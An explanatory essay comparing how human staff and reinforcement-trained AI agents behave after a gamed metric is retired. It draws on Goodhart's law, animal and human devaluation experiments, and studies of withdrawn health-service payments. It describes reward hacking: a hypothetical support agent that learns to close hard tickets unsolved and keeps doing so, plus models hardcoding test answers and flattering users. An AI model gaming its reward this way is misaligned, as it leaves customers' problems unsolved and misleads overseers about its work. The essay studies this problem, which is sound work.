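# What happens when a gamed metric is retired: human employees compared with trained AI policies

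## Gamed metrics, and the argument that people stop where models do not

A metric is a number that stands in for something harder to measure, such as test scores for learning, solved crimes for good policing, or closed cases for satisfied customers. When an organisation ties pay or sanctions to a metric, some of the people it judges game the metric, which means they raise the number without improving the work. AI systems do this too. Developers train many of them by scoring their attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, so if the score has a flaw, the system can learn to exploit it. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

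An organisation that notices the gaming may retire the metric by no longer attaching pay, sanctions or training reward to it. Employees may then stop gaming the metric, because they no longer gain by it. There is an argument that a trained model will not necessarily stop, because training has changed the model itself and withdrawing the reward does not undo that change.

### Goodhart, Campbell and pressure

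Goodhart's law, the best-known remark about gamed metrics, came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the growth of one measure of the money supply, expecting incomes and prices to follow. The economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England for much of this period, describes what went wrong in *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom explained part of the trouble, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

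At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart turned this into a mock law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, says in *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* that the law first appeared in Goodhart's paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted in 1984, deals with the new approach to money and credit that Britain adopted in 1971 and found "troublesome and at times unhappy" to run. Goodhart meant the law as a throwaway line and later said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

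Goodhart's law also covers cases in which nobody games the metric. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines officials who notice that births rise and fall with earlier sales of wedding rings, and who restrict ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway, so a real regularity fails once officials try to use it for control. Gaming is part of Goodhart's explanation of the typical case, in which authorities use a number for control and the people under that control change their behavior because they generally stand to gain by hitting the number.

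Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of the clearest examples, a programme in Texarkana hired contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests may be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value and distort the teaching when the score becomes the goal.

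Campbell also described how some police forces, under pressure to show a high share of solved crimes, did not record complaints until they had solved them. In another of his examples, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff conducted quick, ineffective interviews.

All of this evidence concerns numbers that are still under pressure. Some of it compares a number under pressure with one that is not. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, although the city guarded its elections far more carefully. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs and money, while census figures had decided very little. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) reports a similar comparison by the economist Andersen, who found that in each of a range of developed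 countries, the targeted measure of money related to the wider economy differently from the untargeted ones. Other evidence compares a number before and after it became a target. Soviet planners had several useful summaries of factory output until they made them into goals, after which a nail factory judged by weight made the largest nails it could. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell gives a case that follows a number after it is retired.

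The laws describe how pressure spoils a measure. Lifting the pressure restores the measure only if whoever was gaming it goes back to what they did before. Goodhart's paper does not support that assumption. Steele quotes a passage in which Goodhart warns that past statistical relationships depended on the policy of the time, so nobody can count on them once the policy changes. Dropping a target is also a policy change, so the warning gives a reason to expect some change in behaviour, but no reason to expect the old behaviour to return.

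### A support desk

A hypothetical software company runs a support desk. Each customer message opens a ticket, and staff close it when the problem is solved. The company wants solved problems, but those are hard to count, so it pays a bonus based on the number of tickets closed within a day. Some of the staff discover that they can send a stock reply, close the ticket and let the customer write in again, which opens a second ticket they can also close within a day.

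An AI agent works the same queue. It is a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Together the weights fix the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) has the usual technical definition, in which a policy selects an action with a certain probability for a given state. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. Suppose that at the start, when a ticket needs more than a day's work, the agent closes it unsolved two times in a hundred:

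π(close | hard ticket) = 0.02

The developers train the agent on the company's metric by having it attempt many tickets. Each attempt, from the customer's message to the agent's last action, is one rollout. A grader, here a few lines of code that check the closing time, gives each rollout a reward: 1 if the ticket closed within a day, 0 if it did not. The training process then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions with high reward more likely and actions with low reward less likely. On a hard ticket, honest work gets 0 and a stock reply gets 1. Because the agent occasionally sends the stock reply from the beginning, training can reinforce it, and after enough rollouts its probability might reach 0.9. No one has told the agent to close unsolved tickets, and it did not need to be told that there is a reward.

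Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and developers can continue training from the latest one or return to an earlier one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples or rewards.

On 1 March the company retires the metric. It tells the staff in a memo that closing times no longer affect their bonus, and the developers stop using closing times as the agent's reward. On 2 March a customer reports a fault that will take three days to trace. How would one of the staff handle that ticket, and how would the agent handle it?

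### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting different answers goes like this:

1. Employees game a metric because gaming pays.
2. When the organisation retires the metric, employees learn that gaming no longer pays, and they re-plan.
3. Training on a reward changes the model's policy itself, and the policy need not represent the reward.
4. Retiring the metric leaves the model's weights as they are.
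5. Later training does not reliably undo the change.

Therefore the gaming ends in the staff and may persist in the policy.

On the support desk, an employee who reads the memo no longer has a reason to send the stock reply and starts tracing the fault. The agent has the same weights on 2 March as on 28 February, so its probability of closing a hard ticket is still 0.9. Training has left it with a disposition, a lasting tendency to act a certain way in particular situations, whatever the consequences now are.

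The argument concludes that staff stop gaming a metric once it is retired, while a trained agent may continue. The contrast depends on both claims. If the staff keep closing tickets out of habit, people and models are more alike than the argument allows, even if it is right about the model. The same is true if the agent stops as promptly as the staff do. The claim about the agent is only that gaming *may* persist, which is compatible with its often fading.

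Every one of the premises is in dispute.

Campbell's own examples complicate the claim that people game metrics because it pays. American units in Vietnam had to report counts of enemy dead, and Campbell says that having bodies to count became a military goal in itself, alongside or in place of holding territory. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by saying that higher scores on that one test were the goal they had agreed to. Researchers use the word surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to measure. An employee who sincerely believes that a closed ticket is a satisfied customer has no obvious reason to change when the bonus ends.

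To re-plan, staff also have to read the memo announcing the change, believe it, and think about the next ticket instead of handling it as they handled the last five hundred. A supervisor who still likes to see a high closing rate can keep pressing them to keep it high for months after it stops affecting their pay. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often feel an incentive to show that it has been met.

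The third premise has the most developed defence and has drawn the most argument. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer objects to the common idea that a model receives a reward as a dog receives a biscuit. "Reward is the mechanism by which we select parameters", or weights, Ringer writes. Ringer prefers to compare training to breeding. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the others, and eventually has a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. Support desk staff, by contrast, do receive rewards and know what they are for.

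Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a reason to doubt that a trained policy will aim at reward. If a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever in the AI led to the tidying, such as spotting rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later works out what the button does, that knowledge gives it no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened any pursuit of button presses. Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a policy that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. On the support desk, each reward of 1 came with a closed ticket, so a policy that closes tickets without seeking reward would have earned the same score as one that closes them to get reward.

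That argument does not settle which of the two kinds of model developers have. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a more recent analysis on the same forum as Turner's essay, allows for both. A model may aim at reward or something close to it, or it may pursue a patchwork of stand-ins, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases and flattering the user. Turner also conceded that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference the essay had not analysed. Such a model will have been trained on plenty of writing about rewards and graders before its first rollout. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts more weight on the first possibility. It describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly resembling an aim of doing well in training and evaluations. An agent with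 that aim would be closer to the employee, and might change its behaviour if it were convinced that the grader had changed.

The argument's account of people is also open to doubt. In Turner's opening example of how reward shapes behaviour, a person eats pizza with friends, and the person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite. If people learn this way, a year of bonuses may have changed the staff as well as paid them, and the distinction between having a reason and having been trained is less clear than the argument requires.

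People disagree about what follows from premise 4, but few would dispute its wording, at least while the company keeps the same agent and does not train it further. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and the agent's instructions are part of its situation. If the company adds the memo's text to those instructions, π(close | hard ticket) could stay at 0.9 while π(close | hard ticket, memo) is far lower, without any change to the weights.

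The company could later fine-tune the agent with a reward for fixes that the customer confirms. Closing a hard ticket unsolved would then earn 0, and training should make the agent less likely to do it. The argument holds only if this fails often enough to matter, perhaps because the new rollouts contain few hard tickets, or because the agent learns to leave unsolved only those tickets whose customers never reply. The developers could also go back to a checkpoint from January, before the agent learned to close tickets unsolved, but they would lose everything else it has learned since.

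## Choosing for a reward versus acting from habit: the devaluation test

Suppose that on 2 March, a day after the bonus ended, one of the support staff gets the three-day fault, sends the stock reply and closes the ticket. The employee may not have read the memo, or may have sent the reply out of habit, so the case doesn't necessarily contradict premise 2, that employees re-plan. While the bonus lasted, someone who sent the stock reply for the money looked just like someone who sent it out of habit. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats that press levers for food, and they devised the devaluation test to tell the two apart.

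Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the animal or person knows and wants at the time. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) lists two conditions. The animal or person must know that the action produces the outcome, and must be able to judge whether the outcome is worth having, given current needs and desires. A habit is a learned behaviour that a situation triggers, whether or not the outcome is still worth anything.

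Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, illustrate the difference with Tom, who has a beer when he comes home from work. If Tom drinks to get drunk, any drink with the same effect will do. If he drinks from habit, he will have the beer even when he isn't thirsty and doesn't want to get drunk, but he wouldn't have it at another time or place. Eder and Dignath think the difference is a matter of degree, because goal-directed actions also depend on cues and most habits begin as actions that brought a reward.

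### How the test works

In the devaluation test, an experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by giving it pellets and then an injection that makes it ill. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any pellets. A rat that was pressing for the pellets should now press less, while a rat pressing from habit should carry on.

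Psychologists use the term "extinction" for testing without the outcome. If pellets did arrive, even a rat acting from habit could press, taste something it no longer wanted and learn to press less. As *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* explains, withholding the pellets makes the rat infer the action's new value instead of discovering it.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sucrose drink. Straight after the session, half of them got an injection that made them ill. The others got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, in extinction (with no sucrose delivered), the rats with the immediate injection performed the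 second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a later session, the rats could earn sucrose again. The two groups started out level, but the rats with the immediate injection soon cut down on both actions. That session alone would not have shown the difference between the actions.

Animals also press less in extinction because pressing no longer produces food. Experimenters therefore need a comparison, either with animals that still want the food or with the same animal's responses for a second food that it still wants.

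On the support desk, the memo is the second step. Closing a ticket still raises the count, but the count no longer earns a bonus. The test covers the days between the memo and the first payslip without a bonus. An employee who stops gaming the count only after seeing that payslip has learned from experience, which falls short of what premise 2 requires.

### Practice and habit in animals

Adams and Dickinson ran the test in 1981, as Balleine and colleagues recount. Hungry rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then became ill after eating pellets, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats were tested in extinction, with the lever no longer delivering pellets, those that had become ill after eating pressed less than the others, so they had been pressing at least partly for the pellets. In further work, Adams, Dickinson and their colleagues found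 that rats with much longer training, called overtraining, kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually shifts control of the action from the goal to the situation.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After basic training, some mice had two days on the final schedule of rewards and others had seven. The two-day mice pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they were working for than after filling up on the other one. The seven-day mice pressed just as much either way. In a second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and got fewer drinks. When the experimenters suppressed activity in the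 dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again, which suggests that overtraining had not destroyed what they knew about the drink.

Many other animals have practised at length without forming a habit. Eder and Dignath describe rats that learned two actions, each for a different food. Even after extensive training, the rats worked less for one of the foods once it was made poisonous. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to work for alcohol worked less for it after being given free access, whether they had had 50 training sessions or at least 100, though individual rats varied.

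Even where overtraining has an effect, practice may not be the cause. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* first reports that overtrained rats did not adjust to devaluation, then traces this to how often they had eaten the pellets while hungry rather than how often they had pressed the lever. In a final study, the rats had more chances to eat the pellets when they were not hungry, and the overtrained rats did adjust. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning in rats that is insensitive to devaluation from the start, before they have had much practice.

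A rat can also keep pressing because it does not yet know that it now finds the food unpleasant. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session, then made them ill once. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again before the test. One session is very little time to form a habit, so the others probably did not keep pressing out of habit. Rescorla found that rats could respond less without tasting the food again, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that tasting it matters mainly for actions that come some steps before the food.

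### Practice and habit in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people, too, became less sensitive to devaluation with practice. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, the three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students wore electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant that the left wrist would get a shock unless the student pressed the left pedal within three quarters of a second, and the right side worked the same way. One group of 36 students had two practice trials with each signal, and the other 38 students had 33 trials with each. The experimenters then disconnected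 one wrist, told the students so, and showed each signal three more times without giving any shocks. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

Thirty-three trials may be too few to form a habit, but extra training also made no difference in the two of the five experiments that repeated Tricomi's task.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the link between action and reward and left the reward's value alone. The usual measure of that link is

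ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

In training, students who responded to a shape on the screen earned coins with probability 0.6, and students who did nothing earned none, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was 0.6. In the test, responding still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and it was best to stop responding. Fifty students trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. By the end of training, they responded to both shapes at nearly every opportunity. In the test, their response rate (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell to 0.38 for the heavily practised shape and 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

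Nobody warned these students when the rule would change, and coins kept arriving during the test, so they could learn as they went. They were more like an employee who hasn't heard that a metric was retired and has to work it out from payslips. They also judged the effect of responding very differently from one another, so some who kept responding may not have noticed the change.

Other researchers who repeated Tricomi's experiment found that extra training had no effect and that most people in both groups barely adjusted. Pool and colleagues suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants could take their winnings home to eat later, and some may have pressed out of boredom or because they thought a high total would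 count as doing well.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money. They had 107 students earn gold bars and diamonds of equal value. Of these, 55 trained for two blocks on one day, and 52 were overtrained, with twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which getting gold would reduce their money. Both groups pressed much less for gold, and overtraining did not make students less sensitive to the change. A cluster analysis classed 71 of the 107 as clearly adjusting, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. The clear adjusters included 40 of the 52 overtrained students but only 31 of the 55 with less training, the opposite of what a habit account predicts.

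The students who cut down least tended to be those who disliked gold least after the message, with a correlation of 0.32. The relation was similar but somewhat weaker in the data from two of the earlier snack experiments. Correlations of this size leave much of the persistence unexplained, but they suggest that some people who seemed to act from habit still wanted the reward or had misread the message.

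Turning gold into a loss is also harsher than retiring a metric, since an employee who sends a stock reply on 2 March loses nothing. An experiment that Eder and Dignath review is more like the support desk case. Participants worked for two invented currencies that they could exchange for real money, and then one became worthless. They worked much less for that currency afterwards, and reminders of it no longer prompted them to try to earn it.

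People form habits, but they can usually override them if they have time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants learned which response went with each of four signals, either in one session or over four days. Participants then had to change two of the responses. The four-day group made more errors of habit, but only when they had very little time to respond. A support worker with forty tickets waiting may be under similar time pressure. The worker may also have had more practice, having handled thousands of tickets in a year, whereas none of these experiments trained people for more than four days.

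### Planning and stored values

Computational work on learning offers an explanation of why one action responds to news and another does not. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, describe two ways to estimate what an action is worth. A planner works it out from a picture of what leads to what. In the simplest case, with only one step to consider, the sum is

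value(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, u(o) is what that outcome is worth now, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The alternative is to keep one stored number for each action and correct it after each try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the number.

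Suppose closing a ticket quickly with a stock reply used to earn a bonus worth 1, and properly fixing a fault gives satisfaction worth 0.2. When the memo arrives, a planner sets the value of a higher count to 0, which makes the stock reply worthless, and starts tracing the fault. An employee who relies on stored values still has Q = 1 for the stock reply, because Q doesn't record that its value came from a bonus, so reading the memo doesn't change it. If α is 0.1 and the employee notices after each ticket that no money has come, Q falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and drops below 0.2 after sixteen more stock replies.

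Stored values are useful because they are fast to use. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, an animal plans only if the expected benefit of a better estimate exceeds the reward it could earn in the time planning takes. With practice the stored values become more certain, so planning helps less and the animal starts to act from habit. If two actions are worth about the same, however, a better estimate could still change the choice, so the animal keeps planning. This fits the behavior of the rats that worked for two foods and never formed a habit.

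The model explains the effect of memos less well, because in it the decision whether to plan depends on stored values, which spoken or written news does not change. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are a difficult case. Yet a single on-screen message made most of Vázquez-Millán's overtrained students stop pressing for gold. The equivalent test for a language model is to announce a new grading rule before any further training and see whether its behaviour changes.

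### Four employees after the memo

Four people work on the support desk, and all four sent stock replies while the bonus lasted. Nadia did it for the money. She read the memo, worked out that quick closures no longer pay, and now traces the fault. Owen also did it for the money, but he was on leave when the memo went out. Ruth read the memo and can repeat it word for word, but when a hard ticket appears, she sends the stock reply before thinking. Luis read it too, but over the year he has come to want a high closing rate for its own sake.

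On 2 March, Owen, Ruth and Luis all close the hard ticket unsolved, but only Ruth does so from habit. Owen and Luis are both acting for a goal, Owen because of a false belief about what the count will bring him and Luis because of a desire that the memo did not change. All three have the same closing rate, so a manager who looked only at that might conclude that they were all acting from habit.

The manager could start by asking each of them what a quick closure earns now. De Wit and colleagues similarly asked their students after the test how sure they had been that the shock would no longer come. Owen will say a quick closure earns a bonus. Once he hears otherwise and believes it, he should stop making quick closures, starting with the next ticket. Ruth and Luis will both say correctly that the bonus is gone, but they will keep closing tickets quickly.

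To tell Ruth from Luis, the company could repeat the devaluation test with the closing rate in place of the money, by announcing that a ticket no longer counts as closed if the customer writes back. The stock reply would then no longer raise Luis's closing rate, so he should drop it at once and look for another way to keep the number up, perhaps by marking hard tickets as duplicates. Ruth will probably keep sending the reply, because she wasn't sending it to raise the number.

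A delay or a change of surroundings should also affect them differently. If the software made everyone wait a minute before replying, or if the ticket screen had a new layout, Ruth would have a chance to catch herself and should send fewer stock replies. Luis would still send them, because he chooses to.

Nadia might also keep closing hard tickets if she thought the bonus would be back by summer or that her supervisor still looked at the numbers. Eder and Dignath similarly argue that smokers who had just had a cigarette still worked for more because they knew the craving would return. Before attributing Nadia's stock replies to habit, a manager would have to find out what else she expects a high closing rate to bring her.

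## Why employees are expected to stop, and the cases in which they did

Nadia, who sent stock replies only while they paid, is the kind of employee economists usually assume. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a standard model of such employees. An employer pays someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. A bonus on one task draws attention away from the others. The paper's main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if good measures of output exist and staff respond strongly to bonuses. They also allow for gaming, in which an employee raises the measure by doing things the employer does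 not want, such as manipulating accounts.

### Gaming at a price

A much simpler version, with gaming as the only choice, is enough to show why economists expect it to stop. Suppose the support desk pays a bonus of b for each ticket closed within a day, and an employee closes g hard tickets a week with the stock reply. This earns b × g. It also costs the employee something, because customers write back angry and a supervisor might notice. The first few false closures are easy to hide and later ones are harder, so let the total cost be kg²/2, where a higher k means that the cost climbs faster. The employee's weekly gain from gaming is then

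gain = b × g − k × g²/2

One more false closure adds b to the employee's pay and about k × g to the cost. The employee does best to stop where the two are equal:

g = b / k

If the bonus is £2 and k is 0.1, the employee sends 20 stock replies a week. They bring in £40, at a cost the employee would put at £20. A twenty-first reply would cost £2.05 and earn only £2. If the company halves the bonus, gaming falls to 10 replies a week. If it retires the metric, the bonus falls to zero and gaming stops the same week.

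Gaming stops this quickly because the formula has no term for past behavior. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employee chooses once where to put effort, given the pay scheme, and a year of sending stock replies would change neither b nor k. Premise 2, that employees re-plan, is therefore an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence for it.

The result also depends on the employee knowing about the change and believing it, since people act on the bonus they expect. Owen, who missed the memo, still expects £2, so he sends 20 stock replies. Someone who has read the memo but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company will pay the bonus anyway would act as if b were 50p and send five.

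Changing one's routine must also be free. For Ruth, who sends the reply from habit, it isn't. Suppose that departing from last week's level of gaming has a cost of its own, c × (g − last week's g)²/2. An employee who looks only at the current week would then choose

g = (b + c × last week's g) / (k + c)

If c equals k, gaming halves every week after the bonus ends, from 20 to 10 to 5. It eventually dies out, but a manager who checked after two weeks would still find plenty.

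Finally, gaming must bring no benefit except the bonus. Luis likes to see a high closing rate. If each closure gives him satisfaction worth v, he chooses

g = (b + v) / k

If v is 50p, he sends 25 stock replies a week during the bonus and five a week after it ends, for as long as he feels that way. Praise from a supervisor or a better chance of promotion would have the same effect.

The company could also leave the bonus alone and raise k. If the software kept every ticket open until the customer confirmed the fix, a stock reply would rarely close anything, and even someone who badly wanted the £2 would give up. Raising k removes the opportunity to game the metric, whereas lowering b removes the incentive. AI developers also remove the opportunity when they close a loophole in a training task. Gaming falls either way, so nobody can tell from the decline alone what people wanted from it.

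### Health services that stopped paying

Much of the evidence on withdrawn incentives comes from medicine. In 2004 the UK began paying general practices, the small businesses where family doctors work, for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The framework initially had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. Scotland abolished the payments in April 2016 but kept collecting many of the figures for three years, while England continued to pay. Scottish doctors were thus in much the same position as the support staff after the memo, because their work was still measured but no money depended on the results.

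Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared Scotland and England on 16 indicators. Their data covered nearly all of both populations, including 979 Scottish practices with 5.6 million patients at the start. They used a controlled interrupted time series. They estimated the trend over the three years before Scotland withdrew the incentives, measured how far Scotland then departed from it, and used England to account for anything that affected both countries. Relative to England, 12 of the 16 indicators were significantly lower after one year, and 10 were significantly lower after three years.

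| Indicator (share of patients) | Scotland, 2013–14 | Scotland, 2018–19 | Gap with England after three years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 |
| Foot check in diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure under control in artery disease of the limbs | 85.3% | 69.0% | −18.5 |
| Blood sugar under control in diabetes (loosest target) | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 |
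| Drugs against clotting in heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 (not significant) |

The falls were largest where practices had the most control over what went into the record. Software logs nearly all prescriptions and laboratory results automatically, but a doctor who takes a patient's blood pressure can enter it in a coded field, which counts towards the indicator, or in free text, which doesn't. For a care plan, the practice ticked a box without having to show that the plan was complete or good.

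The 40-point fall in care plans could therefore have several causes. Some doctors may still have been writing plans without ticking the box. Others may have stopped writing them, which would mean worse care. A third group may have stopped ticking the box for plans that barely existed, and only this group would have stopped gaming the metric. Morales and colleagues cannot separate these groups. They conclude that actual care probably got slightly worse, based mainly on the drugs and blood sugar results, which depend least on how doctors keep records.

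Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. One year after payments began, recorded quality was typically 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend, but after three years the median gain was only 0.7 points. One year after payments ended, the median indicator was 10.7 points below trend, and after three years it was 12.8 points below. These figures come from 31 indicators and include the Scottish results. Recorded quality fell furthest for tasks such as foot checks, by a median of 46.1 points after three years, against 2.8 for treatments.

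Even the figures for blood pressure control are hard to interpret, because the scheme counted a patient with no recorded reading as having missed the target. If staff stopped entering readings, the practice's patients would seem to get worse. Ho and colleagues also cite evidence that practices gamed the measure while the payments lasted. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and they tended to be at the payment target. Ho and colleagues do not report whether that difference disappeared when the payments ended, which would have tested premise 2 far better than the indicators themselves.

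Ho and colleagues had data on 14 sets of indicators for which payments were introduced and later removed. After three years, the median gain from paying was 1.4 points and the median loss from stopping was 3.9. In the simple model the two should match, since b returns to zero and nothing else has changed. They warn that the comparison is rough, partly because many practices already did so well in 2004 that they had little room to improve. But they also suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep the work up. Incentives can have lasting effects of this kind, as when parents at Israeli day-care centres kept arriving late after the centres dropped a fine for lateness.

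In one study that Morales and colleagues discuss, practices lost the payments for eight indicators and their performance on them did not fall. But for seven of the eight, they still had a financial reason to do the work. For example, the scheme no longer paid them to measure heart patients' blood pressure, but it still paid them to keep it under control, which they could not show without measuring it. The equivalent on the support desk would be ending the bonus for closed tickets while still paying one for a short queue.

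Practices also responded when payments came back. In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, Matias, Jacobs and Aragón (2024) studied checks for people with serious mental illness that were removed from the payment scheme and later restored. Uptake of weight, cholesterol and alcohol checks fell immediately when payments stopped and rose immediately when they resumed. An unrelated trend is unlikely to have reversed on both dates.

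Doctors' record-keeping matters less in the American case. Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators*, followed 2.5 million adult patients at 35 clinics of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in California. From 1999 to 2003, Kaiser paid its clinics to screen diabetic patients for eye disease, and the share screened rose from 84.9% to 88.1%. Over the next four years, without payments, it fell to 80.5%. The cervical screening rate reached 78.0% in 2000, the last year of payments, and dropped to 74.3% over the next five years. Kaiser then restored the payments, and the rate began to rise again.

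Lester and colleagues counted smear tests in the laboratory's database and visits to eye departments, so these falls reflect fewer people being screened rather than doctors ticking fewer boxes. When Kaiser ended the payments for eye screening, it also stopped sending clinics lists of patients due for a check, which may account for some of the decline. For cervical screening, Kaiser kept both the printed reminders and the performance reports, and the rate still fell, though more slowly.

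The money went to the clinics and did not affect doctors' own pay. Kaiser also moved the money to other indicators, so a clinic could still earn roughly the same total. The clinics may therefore have neglected screening because they were now paid for other things, the shift of attention that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Kaiser ended each payment at all 35 clinics at once, so Lester and colleagues could not compare them with clinics still paid for the same indicator.

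These studies show that recorded performance tends to follow pay, and in Kaiser's case that real work does too. But that work was screening, which Kaiser wanted, rather than gaming. If people drop useful work when the pay for it ends, they would presumably drop gaming as well, but confirming this requires measuring the gaming separately from the metric.

### The tenth visit

A metric can fall even when nobody changes what they do. In 2017 English schools entered pupils 150,000 times for the ECDL, a certificate in IT skills. According to FFT Education Datalab's *Some MATs look to have been hit hard* (2018), that was equivalent to more than a quarter of the pupils taking GCSEs, the national exams at 16. Schools had noticed that the certificate helped their position in the league tables, but the government then removed it from the tables. Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools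 that used controversial ECDL qualification* reports that the average pupil progress score dropped from 0.20 to −0.04 at schools that had entered at least 90% of their pupils. Because the certificate no longer counted, their scores could have dropped whether or not they kept entering pupils for it.

Gaming is easier to measure when the metric has a threshold, because the results of people who game it tend to fall just on the side that benefits them. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, created such a threshold in 2000. It paid home health agencies a set amount for each 60-day episode of care, and the amount depended partly on whether the patient had at least 10 therapy visits (CMS 2007). The tenth visit raised the payment by an average of 97.5%, according to the law firm Benesch. In 2008 Medicare replaced this threshold with new ones at 6, 14 and 20 visits.

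For the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff report on home health and the Medicare therapy threshold* (2011), staff examined four large companies' records from before and after the change. At one company, Almost Family, the share of therapy episodes with exactly 10 visits fell from 9.4% in 2007 to 5.2% in 2008, according to AAPC's *Publicly Traded Companies Changed Therapy Utilization in Response to Reimbursement*. Over the same period, the share with six visits rose from 4.5% to 6%, and the share with 14 rose from 4.6% to 6.1%. At another, Amedisys, the number of patients with 10 visits halved after the change, while the numbers with 14 and 20 visits rose by 33% and 41%, according to AAPC's *Senate Shines Searing Spotlight on Home Health Therapy*.

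Patients' needs are very unlikely to have changed so much in a year, or to have shifted to the new thresholds by chance. Some patients need exactly 10 visits, so part of the remaining 5.2% at Almost Family was probably ordinary care. The rest of the original 9.4% seems to have been driven by the financial incentive, and it disappeared within a year of the incentive ending.

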